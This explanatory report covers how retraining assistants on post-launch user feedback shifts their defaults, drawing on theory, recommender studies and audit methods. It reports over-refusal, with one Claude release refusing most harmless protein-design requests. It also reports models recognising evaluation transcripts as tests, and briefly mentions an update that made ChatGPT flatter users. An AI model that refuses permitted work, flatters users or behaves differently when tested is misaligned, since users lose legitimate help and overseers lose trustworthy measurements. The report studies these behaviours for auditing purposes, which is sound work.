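Hardt's result assumes that every batch contains the same mix of prompts, which is unlikely after a launch. The old pool may hold millions of requests for letters in English and almost none in Amharic. The old data would then slow changes to the model's default English letter for a long time but do little to slow changes in Amharic.

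### When small advantages compound

Some kinds of retraining push a model to an extreme, although the stable-signal theory predicts that it will reflect its users' preferences in moderation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that offers several outputs at a time, where the developer trains the next version only on the ones users pick. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, and users choose the first 55% of the time when they see both. If the model starts by producing each kind equally often, the first kind makes up 52.5% of the next model's answers, then 55%, then 57.5%, and reaches 95% after about 30 rounds.

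An earlier paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), showed that this process converges but destroys variety. Wei and colleagues add that users' tastes may drift towards what the model shows them. If they do, any kind of answer can become the only one, provided it starts with a large enough lead and users already lean towards it. When enough data from a fixed outside source is mixed in, the model reaches the same outcome from any starting point. The team confirmed the pattern on small image generators and on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extended the theory to users who disagree, and found that retraining is stable in some cases and not in others.

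Preference optimisation can also lock in a default. Suppose an assistant always writes Hanna's blunt draft, and 60% of the feedback favours whatever the assistant currently writes. The other 40% is independent, and 80% of that favours the indirect draft. The blunt draft still gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68% of the votes. With a light penalty (τ = 0.1) and a neutral reference model, the next version would write it over 99.9% of the time, and the default would never change. The simple recursion, with the same a and b, instead predicts that the blunt draft would fall to 20%.

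### Users who leave

So far, the new users have kept supplying data however badly the assistant served them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, let them leave. In their model, the number of users in group k changes each round according to

$$N_k(t+1) = N_k(t)\,\nu(R_k) + \text{new arrivals}$$

where R_k is the group's average loss and ν is the share of its members who stay, which falls as the loss rises.

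A fair compromise between two equal groups can be unstable under this rule. Suppose one group wants the answer −1 and the other wants +1. A model at 0 serves both equally, but if one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the next model moves towards it. More of the other group then leave, which moves the model further, until it serves only one group. In one simulation, the model started with similar, high accuracy for both groups, but after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from one of them.

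Users leaving can reverse the drift in the caution example. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 100 old users and 100 new ones, and nobody else joins. After each release, each group loses a share of its members equal to the gap between the model's rate of caution and the group's signal. The developer then retrains the model on feedback from those who remain.

| Release | Share answered cautiously | Old users remaining | New users remaining |
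|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0.80 | 100 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 94 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.717 | 86 | 27 |
| 3 | 0.712 | 79 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.716 | 72 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.726 | 67 | 9 |

The model moves towards the new users for three releases and then back towards the old ones, because most of the people who wanted less caution have left. Someone who tracked only the model's behaviour might wrongly conclude that the problem had fixed itself.

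Hashimoto and colleagues also had 1,000 paid participants use autocomplete systems to copy tweets written in either African-American or Standard American English. They asked participants whether they would keep using the system, then used the answers to simulate the long-term effect. In that simulation, a training method that gives more weight to examples with high loss raised retention among the African-American English group from 0.7 to 0.85. The researchers assigned the tweets, so the participants did not necessarily speak the dialect, and nobody actually left a service.

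People leave different products for different reasons. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) links departures to errors in tasks such as speaker verification, and to rejections in lending. An assistant's refusals could drive users away as rejected loans do, since Kireyev found that refusals sometimes end conversations.

People who leave one assistant may go to another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies groups that choose among several services, each of which retrains on its own users. Except in fragile special cases, the only stable outcomes have each group using a single service. The paper gives language models as a possible example, where one might attract creative work and another homework questions. If Ethiopians moved to a local assistant, the global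 one would lose the data it needed to serve them, and the two would become less alike.

Such a split can be good for users. Dean and colleagues prove that the total loss across all groups never rises as people switch and services retrain. In their simulations, adding more services reduced the total further, though some groups ended up worse off. The guarantee applies only to the total, so a small group can still do very badly. The theory also covers people who opt out altogether, by treating them as users of a service that never retrains.

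### Where the theory doesn't fit language models

The 2020 theorem requires a loss with a single lowest point, which a large neural network's loss doesn't have as a function of its weights. Hardt's main results avoid this problem by describing the model's answers instead of its weights. But they assume that training finds the best possible answer to each prompt, while a real assistant uses one set of weights for every language and topic.

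In the basic theory, people also react to each model as if it were the first they had used, and they finish adapting before the next round of training. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that real adaptation can take years. With releases a few hours apart, much of the feedback on a new model would come from people who had formed their habits with older ones. Other researchers have built versions of the theory in which today's data depends on yesterday's. Developers also change much more than the data between releases, as OpenAI did in the update that made ChatGPT flatter people, and these changes can alter both a and b.

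Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map in the real world. To record one, a researcher would have to release many different models and see how people responded to each, which could be expensive or unethical. The values of a and b in the examples are therefore only illustrations, and nobody outside the companies knows whether b for a commercial assistant is closer to 0.1 or 0.9.

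Trial users may also mislead a developer about the wider population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that a developer trains on one group and then releases to a wider population, when both groups react to the predictions. In the worst case, the first group's behaviour confirms the predictions while the wider population's behaviour contradicts them. For example, early adopters in Addis Ababa might learn to phrase requests in the way the assistant handles best, and their ratings would then suggest that it suited Ethiopians in general. Later users, less willing to adapt, could react to it in the opposite way.

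## Do feedback loops favour new users or the original majority?

Feedback loops tend to favour the original majority when people mainly choose from what the system offers. New users have more influence when they add something of their own, such as a song they searched for or a letter they rewrote. Most of the evidence comes from music and film services, where researchers have studied these loops longest. But people who use a language model as an assistant start to write like it, so data from a new country may partly repeat what the model wrote.

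### A hundred rounds of recommended music

*Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) simulated how repeatedly retraining a recommendation algorithm affects local music, meaning music by artists from the listener's own country. The data covered 11,776 users and about 100,000 tracks from Last.fm, a website that logs what people listen to. In each round, the algorithm recommended ten tracks that a user hadn't played, and the simulated user played one of them, with a mild preference for those near the top of the list. The researchers then retrained the algorithm with the new plays added to the data. They ran 100 rounds with each of six algorithms.

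At the start, local music made up 18% of the average user's listening. The table shows how much had changed after the last round, compared with users' original listening. The accuracy score measures how well each algorithm predicted people's real listening in the first round (higher is better).

| Algorithm | Local music in recommendations | US music in recommendations | Local music in users' histories | Accuracy at the start |
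|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop (most-played tracks) | −47.5% | +15.6% | −22.5% | 0.03 |
| NeuMF (neural network) | −39.7% | +17.0% | −19.5% | 0.08 |
| MultiVAE (neural network) | −21.2% | +7.5% | −10.5% | 0.12 |
| BPR | −6.6% | +3.5% | −7.0% | 0.13 |
| LightGCN | −3.5% | +0.5% | −3.6% | 0.14 |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% | +4.8% | +2.1% | 0.26 |

Local music made up 18% of what people had played but only about 11% of what the NeuMF algorithm recommended. Users' histories changed less than the recommendations because their original listening stayed in the data.

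The choice of algorithm probably mattered so much because some algorithms rely more on overall popularity. Pop uses nothing else, and NeuMF cut local music almost as much. ItemKNN recommends tracks that share listeners with the ones a user already plays, so a Finn who likes Finnish metal can keep getting it as long as the data includes a few other fans. Lesota and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the accuracy scores fit it. An algorithm that has learned little about a person's taste has to recommend what is popular overall. In this data, 45% of plays were of American music, although only 13% of users were American.

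ItemKNN's average stayed steady despite large changes within countries. The share of local music fell by 15% in British users' histories and rose by 28.5% in Polish users'. ItemKNN also changed users' mix of local, American and other music more than any other algorithm except Pop, by the team's measure.

Finnish listeners were among the worst served on that measure under most of the algorithms, but some other countries lost more of their local music. With NeuMF, local music fell by 35% in Finnish histories, 57% in Italian ones and 67% in Japanese ones, compared with 3% in American ones. The Netherlands had fewer users and fewer tracks than Finland, but its listeners' mix changed much less, perhaps because Dutch users already played a lot of American music and little of their own. So a group's loss from a feedback loop may depend on how far its tastes differ from the majority's, and not just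 on its size.

A simulation like this can't show what real listeners would do. Every new play came from the algorithm's own list, so nobody could search for a Finnish band, hear one on the radio or cancel their account. All the simulated users chose the same way. Nobody joined after the first round, so the experiment tests how a feedback loop treats an existing minority, not what happens after a launch.

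### Real listeners and a real launch

Last.fm users are also unusual. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, 2024) compared them with 30,000 users of the streaming service Deezer in France, Germany and Brazil. Only one of the ten tracks that French users played most on Last.fm was by a French artist, compared with seven of the ten on Deezer. In Brazil, local music's share of listening was 2.5 times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm.

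The team trained NeuMF and ItemKNN on data from Last.fm and Deezer. On Last.fm, NeuMF recommended less local music than people played in all three countries. On Deezer, with the same settings, both algorithms recommended more local music than people played. The results differed because the two datasets covered different listeners. Last.fm attracts enthusiasts who mostly speak English, and the French ones preferred old British rock to new French rap. An assistant's early adopters in a new country may be just as untypical, and a loop that starts from their data could entrench their habits rather than those of other people there.

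The effect also sometimes reversed when Matrosova and colleagues trained an algorithm on one country's users instead of everyone's or, in Germany, when they defined German artists by where they come from instead of where they work. They tested only a single round of recommendations, so they can't say whether the local advantage on Deezer would grow or fade with retraining. Half of the team worked for Deezer.

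Netflix launched in 130 countries at once in January 2016. Netflix's *A Global Approach to Recommendations* explains that the company built one recommender for the whole world. The system finds groups of members with similar tastes, wherever they live, and recommends what is popular within each group. In one group that liked a particular kind of anime, Japan had more members than any other country but less than 10% of the total. Netflix argues that pooling data across countries helps most in new or small markets, which have too little data of their own.

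This is convincing for tastes that cross borders. A Kenyan anime fan could get good recommendations on the first day because of fans in Brazil and France. Pooling helps much less with a taste that nobody abroad shares, such as Amharic comedy. Music Ally's *Netflix explains its latest recommendation algorithm tweaks* (2016) quotes Netflix's engineers on this problem, asking whether two people with similar profiles should get similar recommendations if one lives in India and the other in Argentina. They thought two science-fiction fans perhaps should, but expected Indians in general to get more Bollywood films and Argentines more Argentine films.

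Pooled data can also make a local favourite look unpopular. In *Recommending for the World* (2016), Basilico and Raimond, two of those engineers, point out that many algorithms treat not watching something as a sign of dislike, even when the person couldn't have watched it. Suppose a film is available only in Ethiopia, to 1 million of a service's 100 million members, and 200,000 of them watch it. That is 20% of the members who could watch it, but an algorithm that counts everybody else as uninterested will put its audience share at 0.2%. Basilico and Raimond propose making the algorithm account for location.

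Netflix's account shows that a company can design a pooled system to help newcomers. It contains no figures on whether local titles gained or lost viewers under the new system, so it doesn't show how well the design worked.

### Where chatbots differ from playlists

Unlike a music service, a chatbot doesn't choose from a fixed catalogue. In the music simulation, a Finnish user whose ten recommendations were all American had to play one of them, but Hanna could describe a letter the assistant hadn't offered. Her ratings are more like the music case because she can only rate the responses she sees.

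Recommenders also adapt to each user, so a Finn's playlist can stay Finnish even if the service as a whole becomes more American. An assistant asked to write a letter, by contrast, defaults to the same kind of letter for everyone whose prompts are similar.

The time scale is different too. If a developer released one model a quarter, the simulation's 100 rounds would take 25 years, and the developer would have replaced the model's design and most of its other training data long before the end. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, the same 100 rounds would take about three weeks.

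A chatbot's feedback loop could be stronger than a music recommender's in one respect. When people send an assistant's words as their own, a developer who later collects the text may not be able to tell who wrote which part. Recommended songs don't cause this confusion, because nobody thinks the listener composed them.

### Indian essays, American phrases

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) measured how much of a model's style gets into people's writing. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans did the same kinds of task as in *Fluent but Foreign*: three short essays and an email to a boss, all in English. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key.

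Indian and American essays became more alike when both groups had suggestions. Their average similarity, on a scale where identical texts score 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. To find out who had moved towards whom, the researchers compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones. Indians with suggestions moved towards ordinary American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans moved towards ordinary Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and the statistical tests overstate their certainty because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

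Without suggestions, one participant described in an essay worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. With suggestions, another wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would suit almost any festival. Correcting Indians' grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

Indians accepted more of the suggestions than Americans did, which is the most misleading result for a developer. In a typical task, they accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw, against 19% for Americans, and the model wrote 53% of the text in their essays, against 42%. Judged by acceptance rate, the measure Cursor uses for code, the suggestions suited Indians better. But Indians also edited suggestions in more of the tasks and saved less time with each one. They may have accepted more because many were writing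 in a second language. Training a model on acceptances would count them as approval of its style. If a developer collected the finished essays as samples of Indian English, GPT-4o would have written more than half of the text.

### Users who learn to suit the assistant

People also change what they ask. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues gave hundreds of paid participants a quiz or a crossword to solve with help from early models such as GPT-3. As a session went on, participants phrased fewer of their prompts as questions. In the quiz they pasted in the possible answers more often, and in the crossword they typed a few keywords, like a search query. One participant learned to ask for a word's "thesaurus" instead of its "synonym" because that worked better.

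Those tricks are obsolete, but the problem they create for training data remains, because a user's tenth prompt partly reflects what the model did with the first nine. If an assistant handles English better than Amharic, Ethiopian users may switch to English, and if it doesn't respond to hints about family, they may stop giving those hints. Their prompts would then look more like everybody else's, even though their needs hadn't changed.

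Advice may influence people in a similar way. For *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Only some of the chatbots had information about the participant. As the days passed, participants in every group felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent, told it more about themselves and became more willing to take its advice. The daily changes were small. Every group talked to an AI, so the experiment can't separate the chatbot's influence from other effects of taking part.

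If the same thing happens over months of use, people's feedback will become more informative but less independent of the model. In her first week, Hanna objects to the blunt letter because she knows how her relatives talk to each other. After a year of advice about setting boundaries, she might tell the assistant much more about her uncle and also find the blunt letter reasonable. The data least affected by the model would come from people's first weeks with it, though just after a launch those people are all early adopters.

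### Do a population's ideas narrow?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, ask what happens when the whole population learns from a model that is learning from them. They use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to dislodge. In their mathematical model, one assistant and N − 1 users are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The assistant gives each user's opinion a weight λ₁, and each user gives the assistant's opinion a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

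$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The error comes from counting the same evidence twice. A user tells the assistant what they think, the assistant passes it on as part of its own view, and the user takes this as independent confirmation. Above the threshold, the group's confidence grows so fast that new evidence soon has almost no effect. A country that joined late would therefore have little influence, although Qiu and colleagues didn't model newcomers.

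With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, and a service with millions of users would need much smaller ones. But if the developer simply averages users, each user's weight also shrinks as the service grows, to about 1/(N − 1). The condition then reduces to λ₂ > 1, so lock-in happens only if people trust the assistant more than themselves, which is plausible for tax law but less so for how to write to a relative.

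The team also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy held an opinion on a disputed topic and repeatedly consulted an "authority", the same model summarising all their opinions. On all four topics, the copies' opinions converged, usually near one end of the range. The researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows that lock-in can happen under strong trust but doesn't measure how much trust real people have.

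Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, where they measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on messages about morality, politics and religion. If users and models reinforce each other's ideas, variety should start to fall faster when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one. On the team's main measure, this happened at all three switches they could test, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4.

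Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in those to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. New abilities in a new version could draw people towards different tasks without changing their beliefs. The study doesn't compare countries, so a rise in variety could have come from existing users finding new uses or from new kinds of people joining.

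### How much influence do new users keep?

A model of writing style from July 2026 gives new users better prospects than the lock-in model does. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen assume that each person has a preferred style that never changes. What they actually write is a mixture of that style and the assistant's, and the developer keeps retraining the assistant on what everyone writes. They prove that the assistant's style settles at

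$$q^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i(1-\lambda_i)}$$

where r_i is person i's preferred style, w_i is their share of the training data, and λ_i is how far they conform to the assistant, from 0 (not at all) to just under 1. The style the assistant started with doesn't appear in the formula, so the original majority gets no lasting advantage from having been first. This agrees with the theory of stable signals, in which the starting version also drops out. But people who conform more have less influence.

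In this invented example, the style is the share of family letters that are indirect. Existing users prefer 20% and new users prefer 80%. The table shows the share the assistant ends up with when existing users have a conformity of 0.4 and new users have either the same conformity or twice that.

| New users' share of the data | Indirect letters if new users conform equally (0.4) | Indirect letters if new users conform more (0.8) |
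|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 75% | 65% | 50% |

New users who conform at 0.8 have to supply three quarters of the data to have as much influence as the existing users. The two groups would also look more alike in the data than they are. When each group supplies half the data, existing users write indirect letters 26% of the time and new users 44%, a gap of 18 percentage points, although their real preferences are 60 points apart.

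Real differences in conformity may be much smaller than this. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the Indian essays were 53% AI-written and the American ones 42%. If we take those figures as crude estimates of conformity, Indians who supplied half the data would have 45% of the influence, so new users would lose only a little influence by relying more on the assistant. The greater loss is that everyone's writing moves towards the assistant's, which makes differences between groups harder to detect.

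Thejaswi and colleagues also find that when everyone conforms equally, retraining a shared assistant changes the style people converge on but doesn't make them more alike than an assistant that never changes would. Personalised assistants preserve more variety. In simulations with 100 artificial writers, the measure of diversity was about three times as high when each assistant learned only from its own user as when all the assistants learned from the whole population.

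These results hold only if people's underlying preferences stay fixed. If a year of blunt drafts made Hanna prefer blunt letters, r_i would move towards the assistant's style and the original style would regain its advantage. The theory describes style rather than values, and nobody has fitted it to real users.

The writing experiment indicates that people resist suggestions that are plainly wrong for them. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but only five of the 36 Indians who saw suggestions wrote about it, compared with three of the 24 who didn't. No Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity the model suggested. A simple classifier could still tell Indian essays from American ones 83.5% of the time when both groups had suggestions, down from 90.6% when neither did.

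The email to a boss, by contrast, named no dish or festival. Indian and American emails differed in how the writer addressed a superior, which makes this the task most like Hanna's letter. When people wrote without suggestions, the classifier identified their country from the emails alone 82.9% of the time. With suggestions, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 55% for guessing "Indian" every time. The 60% is a rough estimate because only 65 people wrote emails with suggestions. A model trained on texts written with suggestions could still learn from Indians about their food and festivals, but it would learn very little from them about how to write to a superior.

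## Can the drift be detected and traced to its source?

It costs an outsider a few dollars to find out that a model has changed. Showing that one country's data caused the change is much harder, because it requires comparing the model with a version trained without that data, which only the developer can produce.

### The same questions for every release

A fixed panel is a set of questions that an auditor asks every release of the model, with the same wording and settings. For a launch in Ethiopia, it might contain requests for family letters and questions about mixing medicines, each in English, Amharic and several other languages. The auditor classifies the answers, as researchers do when they measure a model's stance on abortion, and compares the share in each category between releases. A change only in Amharic would suggest that the model has learned a separate answer for Amharic speakers,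 while a change in every language would affect users everywhere.

The panel has to be large enough to separate real changes from chance. To detect a move from a share p₁ to a share p₂, an auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent answers from each release. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. In the earlier caution example with b = 0.6, the first release after the launch lowers the share of cautious answers from 80% to 72%, and detecting that takes about 440 answers per release. The third lowers it from 67.2% to 64.32%, which takes about 4,250.

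A series of small steps can therefore pass every test. The table shows the version of the example with stronger feedback (b = 0.9), in which the model drifts slowly from 80% towards 60%. The auditor collects 440 answers from each release.

| Release | Cautious answers | Chance of detecting the change since the last release | Chance of detecting the change since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 11% | 11% |
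| 2 | 76.2% | 10% | 28% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 9% | 49% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 8% | 68% |
| 5 | 71.8% | 7% | 81% |
| 6 | 70.6% | 7% | 90% |

Each test would flag a change 5% of the time even if nothing had changed, so comparing each release only with the previous one is nearly useless here. Auditors should also compare each release with a fixed early version. They should keep that version's full answers as well as its scores, because the company may withdraw the model and the grading software may change.

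Asking the same question several times doesn't produce independent answers. If two answers to one question have a correlation of 0.6, then asking 88 questions five times each gives only as much precision as about 130 independent answers. Auditors can recover some precision by putting the same questions to both releases and counting which answers flip. If 10% flip from cautious to direct and 2% flip the other way, about 145 questions are enough to detect the net eight-point fall in cautious answers.

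Large panels also produce false alarms. An auditor who tracks 50 topics in five languages makes 250 comparisons, and 12 or 13 of them will look significant by chance. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, the auditor needs about 1,175 answers for each topic and language instead of 440, or roughly 294,000 per release. At $12 per million tokens and 300 tokens an answer, that costs about $1,060 before grading, compared with $1.58 for a single comparison with 440 answers.

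### What audits of changing models have found

An early audit shows how easily a panel can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the paper's first version, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. The critics added 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime", that the June model almost always guessed "composite", and that neither usually did the arithmetic. The model's default guess had changed, but the test gave no evidence that it had lost an ability.

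Those models are long obsolete, but the problem applies to any panel where one kind of answer is always right. For example, a model that had started adding warnings to everything would get a top score on a panel containing only requests that deserve a warning.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *RefusalBench* by writing three versions of each request, which ask for the same kind of protein design but differ in how dangerous the target is. In May 2026, they gave 19 models 141 prompts, five times each. The table shows how often three successive versions of Claude Opus refused.

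| Target of the request | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless human protein | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Protein from a risky pathogen | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Toxin or protein from a highly dangerous pathogen | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Refusals of harmless requests more than doubled in one release, but an auditor who asked only about the most dangerous targets would have found no change. The cause may lie outside the model's weights. Weidener and colleagues assigned 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models to the same reason code, which suggests that they came from a filter with a few standard replies.

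Other audits found both increases and decreases in refusals between model versions. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about the genetics of ethnic groups. Only two models refused, and neither refused in its next release. One of them refused in its chat interface but returned a score of 25 through the API, so a panel that switches between chat and API could show a change that never happened.

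Panels can also cover longer conversations, which matters for a default like Hanna's that appears only when somebody objects. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) used 150 scripted conversations per model to measure how long a chatbot kept recommending outside help to a suicidal user who declined it. Of the five model lines with an older and a newer version, OpenAI's changed the most. None of these audits traced a change to training data.

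### Changes that nobody announced

Companies don't announce every update, so auditors may not know when to run a panel. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a test cheap enough to run every hour. It sends the model the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log probabilities that the service reports for the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the test averages them over many requests in two periods and computes

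$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\big|$$

where the two averages are for token i in the first and second period. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times. If the real S is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the model or something around it has changed.

Hourly testing with Chauvin and colleagues' method costs about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one real conversation. The researchers also monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models and none in OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

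Only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reveal log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without them, using prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even with randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in its weights is enough to break the tie. Finding such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most services. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that uses only the model's output.

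Neither test can identify what changed, and a new server can trigger them as easily as new training data. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. If Anthropic had just launched Claude in a new country, an outside auditor might have wrongly blamed data from users there.

### Why averages from live traffic mislead

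Developers can also track averages across the answers their model gives real users, but these averages change when either the model or its users change. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. On difficult requests, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages people to bring it harder problems. Over each user's first two requests, the new model succeeds less often than the old one (81.1% versus 86.7%), although it is at least as good at both kinds of request.

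Li splits such a difference into two parts. For each type of request S, let π be its share of all requests and μ the model's success rate on it, with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one:

$$\underbrace{\sum_S \pi_0(S)\big[\mu_1(S)-\mu_0(S)\big]}_{\text{performance}} + \underbrace{\sum_S \big[\pi_1(S)-\pi_0(S)\big]\mu_1(S)}_{\text{composition}}$$

On the second request in the example, better performance adds 4.4 percentage points and the harder mix subtracts 15.6, for a net fall of 11.1.

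Sorting requests by type separates changes in the model from changes in what users ask only if the requests within each type are equally hard. If a developer counts thank-you notes and letters refusing a loan as one type, a shift from thank-you notes to refusal letters will look like a change in the model. Users' habits can also hide a real change. If Ethiopians have switched to English because the assistant's Amharic was poor, live traffic may show little sign that its Amharic has improved until they try it again.

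Replaying old requests on a new model keeps the mix of requests constant. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. In 12 of 13 comparable cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use a search tool as a calculator. It did so 21 times as often as predicted, mostly because the test setup differed from the real service.

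Replay has another advantage over a panel, because models can often recognise a test. When the team showed GPT-5.2 transcripts from standard evaluations, it classified at least 98.9% of them as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A panel could therefore miss drift in a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

A developer could separate the two kinds of change after a launch by replaying requests from before and after it on both releases. Suppose that the share of cautious answers in live traffic falls from 80% to 66%, and that replay gives these invented results:

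| | Requests from before the launch | Requests from after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 75% |
| New model | 72% | 66% |

Li's method, which counts the change in the model first, assigns eight points of the fall to the model and six to the new requests. If the change in requests is counted first, the model accounts for nine points and the requests for five, because the new model differs more from the old one on the new requests.

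The developer also needs to know how much the figures normally vary. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more within a single release than between releases, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Comparing the week before a launch with the week after could easily show a difference that would have appeared without the launch.

### Values in real conversations

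A panel covers only the questions its designers thought to ask. Anthropic has tried to measure values in real conversations with Claude. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude labelled the values its replies expressed, either in words or through the advice they gave, and produced 3,307 distinct labels. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

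"Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations. "Healthy boundaries", the value behind the first draft of Hanna's letter, was unusually common in relationship advice. But three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than about 125 conversations (0.04%), too few to track a value such as filial piety by country.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* merged the labels into 339 values and found four scales that summarise which values tend to appear together. One scale runs from warmth to rigour, for example, and another from deference to caution. The 309,815 conversations were split equally across three models and 20 languages, with about 5,000 for each combination. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

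Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. On the deference scale, Opus 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.09 standard deviations and its successor, Opus 4.7, leaned towards caution by 0.24, a shift of a third of a standard deviation. With 5,000 independent conversations per release, the method should detect a shift of about 0.06 in a single language, so it is sensitive enough to track drift after a launch.

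The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation in the values Claude expresses. The Decoder notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study, assigned the labels, and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out bias between languages. If Sonnet rates Hindi responses as warmer than they are, this will distort comparisons between Hindi and English much more than comparisons between two releases in Hindi. Language is also a poor guide to a user's country, since an Ethiopian who writes in English counts as an English speaker. Anthropic doesn't know which features of its training data produce the differences.

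### Training the model again without the data

Kireyev needed only chat logs to measure how refusals affect users, because chance partly decides which prompts a model refuses. Training data doesn't vary by chance in this way, because everyone uses a model trained on the same mix. The developer has to create that variation by training two models that start from the same weights and differ only in whether their training data includes the Ethiopian chats.

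Extra training of almost any kind can change a model's answers, so the second twin should be trained on the same number of chats from existing users, on similar topics, instead of the Ethiopian ones. Both twins then answer the panel.

Training is partly random, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If the share of cautious answers varies between such runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the developer needs about 14 runs, seven with the Ethiopian data and seven without it, to detect a three-point effect with 80% power. At the scale of the PLURAL experiments, with eight billion weights and 18,000 pairs of replies, one run should take roughly an hour on a single high-end chip, so 14 would cost well under $100. Runs for a leading commercial model are far larger. Its developer could begin by training small models with and without the data, but small models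 may not respond to the data as large ones do.

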